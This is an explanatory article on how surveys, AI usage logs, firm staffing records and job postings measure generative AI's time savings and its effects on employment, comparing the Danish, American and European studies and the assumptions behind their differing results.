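The share of firms that use AI is a poor measure of how much labour AI could have replaced. Worker surveys are a better one because they cover how often and how long people use AI, and how much time it saves them. The responses suggest that in spring 2026 American workers used generative AI during about 6 percent of their working hours and saved time equal to about 2 percent of their total working hours.

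### How surveys measure use

In August 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily, according to the polling company Gallup. A year earlier, Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put these shares at 45, 23 and 10 percent, using Gallup's web survey of 23,068 employees. Daily use grew proportionally much faster than overall use.

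How often people use generative AI roughly indicates how many hours they spend on it. In 2024 data from the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, 52 percent of people who used it every workday spent an hour or more a day on it, compared with 7 percent of people who had used it in the past month but not in the past week.

Each quarter, about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 answer the Real-Time Population Survey, which includes direct questions about hours. They first report whether they use generative AI for their job. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of workers who said yes rose from 41 percent in November 2025 to 45 percent in May 2026. Gallup's 53 percent is higher partly because it includes people who use AI only a few times a year.

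Workers who used generative AI in the previous week report whether they used it on one, several or all of their workdays. They also choose among four ranges for the time they spent actively using it on those days, from less than 15 minutes to more than four hours. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming use these answers to calculate a lower and an upper limit on hours of use, and report the midpoint. Someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used a chatbot for 15 minutes to an hour each day could have used it for 1.25 to 5 hours. The midpoint is about 3.1 hours, or 8 percent of their working hours.

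Another question is how many more hours the person would have needed to do the same amount of work without AI. By this measure, generative AI saved 1.4 percent of all working hours in late 2024, 2.0 percent in late 2025 and 2.2 percent in spring 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

Respondents sign up online and receive a small payment, so they may be more comfortable with technology than other workers. But the survey's results for employment, hours and earnings are close to the government's, and its estimate of ChatGPT use matches that of a survey that included people without internet access. Bick and colleagues consider their adoption figures a lower bound, because people may not notice AI built into other software.

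### From users to hours saved

The share of all working hours that AI saves is the product of three numbers:

*share of hours saved = share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent using it × time saved per hour of use*

Suppose 41 percent of workers use AI, each for 10 percent of their working hours, and save a quarter of an hour for each hour of use. Workers would then use AI in 4.1 percent of all working hours and save time equal to 1.0 percent of all working hours. The 10 percent and the quarter of an hour are invented, but survey values can replace them.

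According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2 percent of workers used generative AI for work in a typical week in the second quarter of 2026, and they used it during 6.3 percent of all working hours. If users work as long as other people, they spent about 16 percent of their own hours on it (6.3 divided by 39.2), or 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. It saved 2.2 percent of all working hours, which is about 34 percent of the time spent using it, or 20 minutes for each hour of use. The same calculations can be done for late 2024, when Allen's figures imply that 26 percent of workers had used generative AI in the past week.

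| | Invented example | Late 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using AI | 41% | 26% | 39% |
| Share of their hours spent using it | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Time saved per hour of use | 25% | 34% | 34% |
| All working hours that involve AI | 4.1% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| All working hours saved | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.2% |

Almost all the growth came from new users. Bick and colleagues find that the average user's weekly hours of AI use have been flat, although the FRED Blog describes existing users as using AI more. Individuals may still be increasing their use, since newcomers probably start with a few simple tasks and pull the average down. People who were already using generative AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. The average worker has 4.7 tasks in total.

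The time saved per hour of use has not risen, which is more surprising because AI tools improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026. The survey's answer options may partly explain this. The highest option for time saved is "more than four hours a week", so a programmer whose saving grew from 5 hours to 15 would give the same answer both times.

Time savings also vary by occupation. In business and financial jobs, which include accounting, they rose from 1.5 percent of hours in early 2025 to 3.2 percent in early 2026, according to Bick and colleagues. But AI use varies widely among people with the same job. In four out of five detailed occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but more than 70 percent use it in only about one in six. Occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses it.

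Studies that use exposure scores as a stand-in for adoption can overstate how many workers use AI. Based on exposure scores, Bick and colleagues expected 54 percent of receptionists to use generative AI, but only 8 percent did. For bank tellers the figures were 52 and 18 percent, and for customer service representatives 61 and 30 percent. Employment of young workers in these occupations has been weakening in the ADP payroll data. If AI is the cause, receptionists' own use of chatbots is unlikely to explain it. Employers may instead have installed software that answers calls, which the remaining receptionists wouldn't report using.

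### Why saved time need not reduce paid hours

The average user saves about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, so 18 users together save the equivalent of one full-time job. Their employer can cut a job only if the other 17 can take over its work. That may be possible in a team of 18 claims handlers, but it is much harder when the savings are spread among people who cannot do each other's jobs, such as a lawyer, a receptionist and a payroll clerk.

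Most employees also have fixed hours, so finishing a task sooner doesn't shorten their contracted hours. They can use the time saved to take on other tasks, as most Danish chatbot users did, or to do the same tasks more carefully. Paid hours fall only when the employer reduces them or leaves a vacancy open.

Some of the time workers report saving is time they would not have worked without AI. The survey asks how long the same work would have taken without AI, but people use AI for some tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a worker uses AI to finish in 4 hours what would otherwise have taken 10, but 3 of those 10 hours would have gone to tasks the worker would have skipped without AI. The worker would report saving 6 hours. Without AI, however, the employer would have paid for only 7 hours of work, so the real saving is 3 hours.

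A survey by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, suggests that this difference is large among heavy users. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers and academics, how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. It gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken far longer but doesn't matter much to the project.

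### How well people judge the time they save

People may also be wrong about how much faster they work with AI. METR tested this in a trial with 16 experienced software developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers thought AI had made them roughly 20 percent faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

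AI may no longer slow developers down. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced time per task by an estimated 18 percent for the ten developers who returned from the first experiment and by an estimated 4 percent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase for returning developers and from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase for new recruits.

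These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the experiment, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore left out the people and tasks AI would have helped most. METR believes that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

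METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion from the first trial than that AI slows developers down. In the 2026 survey, METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could review published work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

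Software logs can record how long people worked, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memory, but they still have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) used a language model to make this estimate for 5,305 records of work with Claude Code, a programming agent, by seven METR staff in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper bound. The main reason, according to Epoch AI, a research group that has made similar estimates, is that engineers without AI would build less or build something different.

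The national survey could contain a similarly large error. Its respondents report saving about 20 minutes for each hour of use, so they believe AI cut 80 minutes of work to 60, or by 25 percent. If they were as wrong as the developers in the first trial, the work would have taken about 15 percent longer with AI. There is little reason to apply that error to the whole workforce, since the trial covered 16 experts using now-outdated tools on software they knew well. But METR notes that surveys have generally found larger productivity gains than experiments, so the 2.2 percent is more likely to be too high than too low as a measure of the time users save.

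If only half the reported saving is real, AI saves 1.1 percent of working hours, and turning all of that time into job cuts would eliminate half as many jobs as the survey implies. A smaller loss would also be harder to detect, so failing to find one would be even weaker evidence that no jobs were lost.

### What AI companies' usage logs record

AI companies can measure AI use from their records of conversations, without surveying people. Anthropic publishes data on Claude use in its Economic Index, which sorts conversations by the tasks in O\*NET. In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory used these data in a report for Anthropic to build a measure they call observed exposure.

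A task counts towards an occupation's score if a language model could in theory speed it up and the logs contain enough work-related use of Claude for it. The task gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude only assists a person. Massenkoff and McCrory then average these weights across the occupation's tasks, in proportion to the time workers spend on each. If workers spend 40 percent of their time on a task that Claude automates, 30 percent on one where it assists, and 30 percent on one that doesn't appear in the logs, the score is 40 plus half of 30, or 55 percent.

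Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have a score of zero. Actual use is far below what is possible in theory. In computing and mathematical occupations, for example, language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks, but the score for use is 33 percent.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among workers in the top quarter of scores and workers with a score of zero. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and they estimate that their method could detect a change of about one percentage point. If employers had cut staff in business and financial jobs to match the 3.2 percent of hours saved, and nobody dismissed had found other work, unemployment in those jobs would have risen by about three points. This is good evidence that employers have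 not dismissed people on that scale.

The unemployment data are weaker evidence about people who were never hired, because the survey assigns unemployed people to their previous occupation and a graduate looking for a first job has none. To study hiring, Massenkoff and McCrory counted how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. The rate at which they entered highly exposed occupations was 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a difference that is only just statistically significant. The rate did not fall for workers over 25. This agrees with the payroll data, although some of the young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, found different ones or gone back to studying.

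The exposure measure depends on matching conversations to occupations, and Bick and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the logs allow this. When a lawyer asks a chatbot to polish a contract, the software that sorts the conversations usually has no information about the user's occupation and may classify the task as editing. In OpenAI's data, more than 15 percent of messages fall under editing written materials, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4 percent of workers. Such misclassification makes the exposure scores too high for those occupations and too low for lawyers.

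Counting conversations also gives more weight to tasks that take many attempts. If equal numbers of people use a chatbot for two tasks, but one takes ten messages and the other takes one, the first will look ten times as common in data that count messages. OpenAI counts messages, while Anthropic counts conversations. The companies' customers also differ. Designing computer systems makes up 17 percent of use in Anthropic's data but 0.1 percent in Microsoft's and 2 percent in the worker survey. Across all 332 types of task, the correlation between the Anthropic and Microsoft figures is only 0.08, where 1 means perfect agreement.

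These errors affect other research, including the Yale Budget Lab's analysis and the finding that young workers' employment has grown less in jobs where Claude users hand over whole tasks. Random sorting errors would only weaken such a pattern. But if the errors raise the scores of computing and office jobs in particular, and hiring in those jobs fell for other reasons, researchers could wrongly attribute the decline to AI.

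The logs also contain no information about people who don't use AI, or about how many staff an employer has. The early data from OpenAI and Anthropic left out employers' accounts, but both companies have since released figures on business use.

Agents that work without a person present are especially hard to measure. Suppose an insurer uses an agent to process claims overnight, which clerks used to do. A worker survey would miss it because no employee is using it, and Anthropic's logs would miss it if it ran on another company's model. If it ran on Claude, the task could count towards observed exposure, which includes requests from customers' software, but Anthropic would not know whether a clerk had lost work. Massenkoff and McCrory increasingly see customer service tasks in such requests. This may help explain why customer service ranks second on their measure although only 30 percent of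 its workers say they use generative AI. The clerks' lost hours would appear in the insurer's staffing records.

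## Whether firms that adopt AI employ fewer people

To find out whether an employer has fewer staff because of AI, researchers need its staffing records and the date it began using AI. Denmark has both for thousands of firms. In September 2026, economists at Danmarks Nationalbank, the central bank, reported that employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11 percent below its earlier path, relative to firms without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard, also studying Denmark, found no such shortfall, and studies of firms elsewhere have found either no job losses or faster hiring. Firms that adopt AI are not typical, and the studies make different assumptions about how those firms would have grown without it.

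### Danish firms that began using AI in 2023

Statistics Denmark surveys firms about their use of technology as part of an EU-wide survey. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, dropped the AI questions in 2022, but Denmark kept asking them, so Bonin and colleagues could identify the firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They wanted early adopters because employment adjusts slowly and because so many firms used AI by 2025 that the rest were no longer a credible comparison group. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, almost entirely because of tools that generate text and code. Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) puts the current share at 59 percent.

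The researchers matched the survey answers to a register of every wage payment in Denmark, which shows each firm's monthly employment. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), the slides for an earlier version of the study, describes a sample of about 4,000 firms and 800,000 workers.

Before they used AI, adopters were already larger than other firms and had more staff in exposed occupations. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) also finds that larger Danish firms and those with better digital infrastructure are more likely to adopt AI and related technologies. Comparing headcounts directly would mix these differences with any effect of AI. Bonin and colleagues instead fit a trend to each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022, extend it into later years, and measure how far the firm's employment deviates from it. They then compare the adopters' deviations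 with those of firms in the same industry that report no AI use.

Suppose an adopter had 50 employees at the end of 2022 and had been growing by 4 percent a year. On that trend, it would have about 56 employees three years later. If it still has 50, it is 11 percent below trend, although its workforce has not shrunk. If similar firms without AI are exactly on their trends, the method gives a gap of 11 percent. The June slides show employment growing at both adopters and non-adopters, so the average shortfall reflects slower growth than the trend, not a fall in employment.

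The gap opened in 2023, reached about 6 percent after two years and kept widening at about the same pace. Adopters hired fewer people, but their existing staff did not leave at a higher rate. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about 24 percent below trend. The shortfall was larger among young, university-educated workers, and wages did not change.

All of the gap comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, a measure that counts two half-time employees as one. By late 2025, employment at these firms was about 15 percent below trend. Total employment at larger adopters stayed on trend, but they shifted their mix of staff away from exposed occupations.

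Among the smaller firms, the fastest-growing adopters grew about as quickly as the fastest-growing non-adopters. The difference appears among firms with middling or weak growth. One possible explanation is that AI lets a firm with little new business leave a vacancy open, while a firm with many new orders still needs more people. Another is that struggling firms turn to AI to save money.

Employment in exposed occupations fell about 25 percent below trend at adopters, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. The average shortfall of 11 percent implies that exposed occupations make up about 22 percent of adopters' jobs and account for only half of the missing jobs. The other half are jobs that AI is less able to do. A firm with fewer accountants may also need fewer cleaners, but the 7 percent shortfall could instead reflect a business slowdown unrelated to AI. If that slowdown affected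 every occupation equally, AI could account for only the extra 18 percentage points in exposed jobs, or about 4 percent of adopters' total employment.

The shortfall is not visible in Denmark's total employment because the smaller adopters employ few of the country's workers. If they employed 3 percent, for example, a 15 percent shortfall would reduce national employment by only 0.45 percent, even if none of the people they would have hired found other work. Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, thinks these people found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). If some of them joined firms in the comparison group, the gap would overstate the loss.

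Bonin and colleagues also find falling employment in AI-exposed industries as a whole. They attribute only about a quarter of this pattern to adopters falling behind other firms in their industry. The rest arises because exposed industries contain more shrinking firms, whether or not those firms use AI. Researchers who rely only on exposure scores could mistake the whole decline for an effect of adoption. The decline shared by adopters and non-adopters may still include work lost to AI.

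Krogstrup told reporters that "the transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark". She would call the result only a sign that firms are adapting to AI, not a sign that AI has started taking jobs (Myllerup, 2026, in *Nationalbanken*).

### How much of the gap AI could explain

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, because a firm's decisions about AI and staffing may both follow from a wider strategy. An owner who has decided to stop expanding might buy AI tools and freeze hiring in the same month.

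AI is probably at least part of the explanation. The gap opened in the year these firms adopted AI, it is largest in the occupations whose tasks AI can do, and it comes from these firms hiring fewer people. It also persists when the researchers weight firms differently. In the June slides, the gap after two years was about 8 percent, or about 14 percent when they weighted non-adopters to resemble adopters more closely in size, hours and pay before 2023. The September estimate for two years is 6 percent.

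The main reason for doubt is that the trends come from only two years, when many businesses were recovering from the pandemic. Firms that hired quickly then may have slowed their hiring later even without AI. If annual employment growth fell by 4 percentage points more at adopters than at non-adopters, the gap would widen steadily, as the observed gap did, and reach about 11 percent in under three years.

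Before 2023, employment at adopters and non-adopters tracked its trend almost identically. This does little to resolve the doubt, because fitting a straight line to each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022 keeps its average departure from the line in those years close to zero. Trends from a longer or more normal period, such as 2015 to 2019, would provide a better test. The Danish wage records go back to 2008, so researchers could run this test for the older firms.

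The gap is also probably too large for AI use alone to explain. About half of adopters said AI had not yet been profitable for them, which is hard to reconcile with AI cutting their need for labour by 11 percent. American workers report that AI saves only 2.2 percent of all working hours. Danish adopters may save more, and some may have held back hiring because of what they expect AI to do later.

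The monthly wage records made the gap much easier to detect. When Bonin and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same firms' annual balance-sheet data, which most studies of adoption use, the confidence interval ran from roughly an 8 percent fall in employment to a 5 percent rise. That range includes no effect and the 6 percent shortfall after two years. Null results from annual accounts are therefore weak evidence against job losses of this size.

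### Why the two Danish studies disagree

Humlum and Vestergaard's null result comes from a study that differs from the central bank's in almost every part of its design.

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports adoption | Workers | Firms |
| What counts as adoption | The employer encourages chatbot use | The firm first reported using AI in 2023 |
| Employers covered | 7,000 workplaces | About 4,000 firms |
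| Occupations covered | 11 exposed occupations | All occupations |
| End of the data | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Comparison group | Workplaces that do not encourage chatbot use | Firms in the same industry that report no AI use |
| Main result for employment | No difference, with effects above 2% ruled out | 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |

The different end dates explain only part of the disagreement. By the end of 2024 the central bank's gap was already about 6 percent, three times the largest effect consistent with Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates.

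The contrast between their two groups of workplaces is also weak, because many people use chatbots without encouragement. Where employers encourage use but provide neither a company chatbot nor training, 18 percent of workers use chatbots daily. Where employers take no initiative at all, 7 percent do. The difference is only 11 percentage points. If chatbots affected employment only through daily use, the largest effect consistent with the null result would be:

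*2 percent of workplace hours ÷ 0.11 additional daily users per worker = about 18 percent per additional daily user*

Each additional daily user could therefore have reduced the labour needed by almost a fifth of a full-time job without the study detecting it. That reduction is more than three times the saving the average American user reports.

This arithmetic gives an implausibly large effect when applied to the central bank's result. If the share of workers who use AI daily were only 11 points higher at adopters than at non-adopters, an 11 percent shortfall would mean that each additional daily user had replaced a whole job. If the difference were 50 points, each would have replaced 22 percent of a job, which is less implausible. The true difference is unknown because Bonin and colleagues record only whether a firm uses AI. It may well be larger than in the worker survey, since their comparison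 firms report no AI use, although some employees at those firms probably use chatbots without telling anyone.

Firm size could also explain part of the disagreement. The central bank economists find no overall shortfall at firms with 100 or more full-time-equivalent employees, so a sample with many workplaces in large organisations would show a smaller average effect. Humlum and Vestergaard could test this by repeating their workplace comparison for small firms alone.

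The studies also handle trends differently, which can bias their estimates in opposite directions. Humlum and Vestergaard's trend adjustment can remove part of an effect that grows slowly. Bonin and colleagues project the trend from before AI adoption forward, so an ordinary slowdown can look like an effect of AI.

Both sets of results would fit a modest reduction in hiring at smaller adopters, amounting to well below 11 percent of their employment. Humlum and Vestergaard's data end too early to show much about firms that made greater use of AI in 2025.

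### Using American firms to predict European adoption

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues try to avoid the bias that arises because firms choose whether to adopt AI. They use data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States. They match each European firm with similar American firms, then use the adoption rate among those American firms to predict whether the European firm uses AI (economists call such a predictor an instrument). A Belgian manufacturer might buy AI tools because it is losing money, but its losses don't change how many American manufacturers use AI, so they should not distort the estimate.

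In a simplified example, European firms with many AI-using American peers are 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than those with few. If the firms with many employ 1 percent fewer people after other adjustments, the estimated effect of adoption is a 5 percent loss of employment (1 ÷ 0.20). This assumes that the American adoption rate is related to European employment only through AI use in Europe. If a slump in the same industry on both continents caused the 1 percent difference, the method would wrongly attribute a 5 percent loss to AI. A boom on both continents could also hide a loss that AI did cause.

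Aldasoro and colleagues find that AI adoption raises output per worker by 4 percent in the short run and does not reduce employment. They attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning each worker has more equipment, software or other capital to work with. Employees of AI-using firms also earn higher wages.

This is better evidence than simply comparing adopters with other firms, because it removes problems specific to a single company. It also conflicts less with the Danish central bank's result than it might seem. Medium and large European firms gained most of the productivity benefits, and large Danish adopters showed no overall fall in employment. A shortfall limited to small firms could be hard to see in an average across firms of all sizes. Instruments also tend to make estimates less precise, since they use only the part of adoption that the instrument predicts.

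*AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that European Central Bank researchers compared employment at firms that use AI and firms that don't, and concluded that AI is not yet replacing jobs. The researchers adjusted for firms' size, age, turnover, profitability and other characteristics. AI may change turnover and profitability, so adjusting for those two could hide part of its effect on jobs.

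### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Payment records can show both whether a firm uses AI and how much. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links Ramp's records of card and bill payments to headcounts from Revelio Labs, which estimates firms' employment from online professional profiles. The sample has 21,559 American firms.

A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 on AI. The accounting firm with two regular chatbot users would probably not count as an adopter, since two $25 subscriptions come to only $50 a month. Kharazian and colleagues measure intensity as monthly AI spending per employee over those three months. The top third of adopters by this measure spent an average of $34 per employee a month, and the rest spent about $3.

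The $100 minimum also makes small adopters look like intensive users. At that minimum, a firm with five employees spends $20 per person, while one with 200 spends 50 cents. The heavy spenders averaged 27 employees, compared with 193 for the light spenders. A firm may also use a cheap tool heavily, which its spending would not show.

Over the two years after adoption, headcount at heavy spenders was on average 10.2 percent higher than at similar firms that had not yet adopted AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 15 percent. Entry-level headcount was 12 percent higher, and headcount in sales, engineering and customer service also grew. Total headcount at light spenders was an estimated 0.6 percent lower, with an interval from about 4 percent lower to about 3 percent higher.

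This interval is compatible with the early Danish result. A gap that widens steadily to 6 percent over two years averages about 3 percent, which is within the range for light spenders. The share of entry-level workers at these firms also fell by about half a percentage point. That could reflect reduced junior hiring, but their number did not fall significantly.

Almost all the workers at adopting firms worked for light spenders. Multiplying the number of firms in each group by their average size gives about 770,000 workers at light spenders and 44,000 at heavy spenders. If the estimated changes applied to these workers, a 10.2 percent rise at heavy spenders would add about 4,500 jobs, and a 0.6 percent fall at light spenders would remove about 4,600. The study is therefore evidence that employment grew rapidly at a small set of firms, not that it rose across adopting firms as a whole.

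It is also doubtful that AI caused the heavy spenders to grow. Kharazian and colleagues show that adopters were already growing faster than firms that never adopted, with median growth of 6 percent a year compared with 1.6 percent. About 34 percent of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with under 10 percent of the others. A start-up that has just raised money may use it to buy AI tools and hire staff in the same few months.

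To reduce this problem, the researchers compare adopters with firms that would adopt later and spend at a similar level. This is a much better comparison, but it does not remove differences in when firms raise money or launch a product. Heavy spenders' headcount differed significantly from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption. When the researchers examined sectors separately, only the information sector, which includes many software and media companies, showed a statistically significant gain.

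The amounts involved also suggest that AI spending is partly a sign of a growing firm. The average heavy spender had 27 employees and initially paid about $900 a month for AI. A 10.2 percent gain in employment would add almost three employees, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the group's average salary. AI could help a firm win enough business to pay them, but new investment or a successful product seems at least as likely to explain the hiring.

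Two of the paper's three authors work for Ramp, and the third works for Revelio Labs. Ramp handles its customers' payments, so it benefits commercially when businesses spend more and keep growing. The paper advises young people choosing between similar firms to join one that uses AI, which goes well beyond what its evidence supports. Ramp's commercial interest does not make the estimates wrong, and the paper reports the weak results for light spenders and the differences before adoption. But Ramp's payment records are private, which makes the findings harder for other researchers to check.

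The choice of comparison could reverse the apparent effect of AI. Suppose a group of firms increased employment by 10 percent a year in 2021 and 2022, adopted AI, and then grew by 6 percent a year for three years, while firms that never adopted grew by 2 percent a year throughout. The adopters would end up with 11 percent fewer workers than if they had kept growing at 10 percent, but 12 percent more than if they had grown at 2 percent. A researcher who compared each firm with its own earlier trend, as the Danish central bank economists did, would find missing jobs. A researcher who compared the two groups' growth after adoption would find that adopters hired faster. Yet AI might not have affected employment in either group.

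## What job postings reveal about hiring

When employers cut hiring, headcount falls only as fast as people leave, but job postings should fall almost at once. If employers respond to AI by leaving vacancies unfilled, the effect should appear in postings before it appears in headcount.

Evidence from Europe suggests that employers adjust to AI more by hiring fewer people than by cutting existing staff. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Fewer people have also left their jobs, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. In Sweden, according to ProMarket, the change in departures among workers aged 22 to 25 was about a quarter as large as the fall in hires.

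### AI skills as a sign of adoption

Few job postings mention AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job board Indeed, put the American share at 4.2 percent in December 2025. Among the fields it highlights, the share ranged from 9 percent in human resources to nearly 45 percent in data and analytics. But the number is growing quickly. In Australia, postings that name AI skills rose 72.6 percent in the year to October 2026 while all postings fell 6.4 percent, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*.

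A job posting may mention AI because the employer uses it to screen applicants, even if the job itself doesn't involve AI. Wilson (2026) reports in *Ontario* that the share of postings mentioning AI tripled in that Canadian province. Since January 2026, Ontario has required many employers to disclose in postings whether they use AI to screen applicants, which may explain part of the rise.

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber tested whether firms that adopt AI go on to post fewer jobs. They measured adoption in two ways and used data from September 2023 to November 2025 from Lightcast, a company that collects postings from job boards and employers' websites.

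The first measure is the share of firms in each of 72 industries that reported in the BTOS that they used AI to produce goods or services, or planned to. Liu and Webber compared these shares with postings one, three, six and twelve months later. Seven of the eight estimates are indistinguishable from zero, and the eighth is positive. But the estimates are imprecise. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for current use at six months implies that an industry where every firm used AI would post about a third fewer jobs than one where none did.

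The second measure is the share of a firm's own earlier postings that asked for AI or machine learning skills. The estimates are very precise because they cover more than a million firms. At the average level of AI postings, adoption is associated with a 0.04 to 0.13 percent rise in total postings over the next six months, and with no change after a year. Liu and Webber do not claim that AI caused the rise.

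Job postings provide good evidence that firms recruiting AI specialists did not then cut their total postings. They provide little evidence about firms that only give their existing staff a chatbot, since just 5.5 percent of firms posted an AI-related job in 2025. Total postings would also stay the same at a firm that replaced ten junior openings with ten senior ones.

### Firms that recruit people to introduce AI

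In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) follow junior and senior staff separately. They count a firm as an adopter if it has ever advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Of 199 million American postings since September 2021, about 603,000 contained a relevant term, such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering". They used a language model to pick out about 132,000 that were for such a role. Those postings came from 10,433 firms, or 3.7 percent of the 281,000 in the sample.

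The staffing data come from the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers between 2015 and March 2025, which Revelio Labs classifies by seniority. According to the May 2026 revision, junior employment at adopters followed the same path as at other firms until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters it fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment grew faster at adopters, as it had since 2015.

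Hosseini and Lichtinger find about the same gap when they compare junior with senior staff at the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits both groups equally, such as falling sales. Junior jobs also declined more in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed occupations. In a sample of 1,000 firms, the tasks most exposed to AI became less common in adopters' junior postings but not in their senior postings, although the junior result is only marginally significant.

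Reduced hiring was the main cause. Relative to other firms, adopters hired 4.0 fewer junior workers a quarter. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a reduction of about 80 percent from an average of 5.06 junior hires, but that average appears to cover all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. Adopters hire about 30 workers a quarter, half of them junior, so the reduction is closer to 27 percent.

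The lower figure also fits the fall in employment. Adopters have about 226 junior employees on average. With 4.0 fewer hires and 1.1 fewer departures each quarter, they would have about 17 fewer junior employees after six quarters, a fall of 8 percent.

The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment began to fall in early 2023, when fewer than one in 20 of the eventual adopters had posted an AI role. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms hired fewer junior workers because they expected AI to do the work later, but they cannot test this directly.

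They also measure employment from the date of each firm's first AI posting. Junior employment is flat for two years before that date and falls 8 percent over the two years after it. The decline after posting cannot fully account for the 9 percent gap in mid-2024, because more than a third of adopters had not yet posted an AI role by then. Some of the decline probably came before the postings. These firms may have started using AI before they advertised for specialists, or may have cut junior hiring for another reason.

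Adopters average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and about half are in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether interest rates could explain the gap in junior employment by looking at unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021. Junior employment did not react more strongly at future adopters than at other firms. That weakens the interest-rate explanation, although rates never rose as steeply in those years as in 2022 and 2023.

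The adopters' size also makes the result hard to reconcile with the Danish central bank's study, in which only firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents fell behind. The conflict with Liu and Webber is easier to resolve. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that total postings at adopters fell relative to other firms from early 2023. Liu and Webber compare each firm with itself, using data that begin in September 2023, so they would miss an earlier drop that persisted.

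### Postings in exposed occupations

Researchers can count job postings by occupation without having to identify AI adopters. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) does this with Lightcast data and Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. Postings in more exposed occupations fell behind the rest, but the gap began to open before 2022 and stopped growing after 2023. The researchers conclude that AI is not the main cause of the hiring slowdown.

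*Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by Dodini and Smith at the Dallas Fed, uses the same two sources but reaches a different conclusion. It compares occupations within the same industry, so a general slump in technology companies would not affect the result. In Texas, a 10-percentage-point larger share of automatable tasks was associated with 5 percent fewer postings by the end of 2023 and 8 percent fewer by early 2025. National results are similar.

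Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total online postings in Texas by 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025. A drop that size would barely show up in employment figures. If hiring fell by 2.6 percent and a fifth of workers left their jobs each year, headcount would be only about 0.5 percent lower after a year.

The estimate could be too high if employers moved vacancies from exposed occupations to others. Suppose an employer used to post 50 jobs in exposed occupations and 50 in others, and now posts 46 and 54. Exposed postings have fallen 15 percent relative to the others, but the total is still 100.

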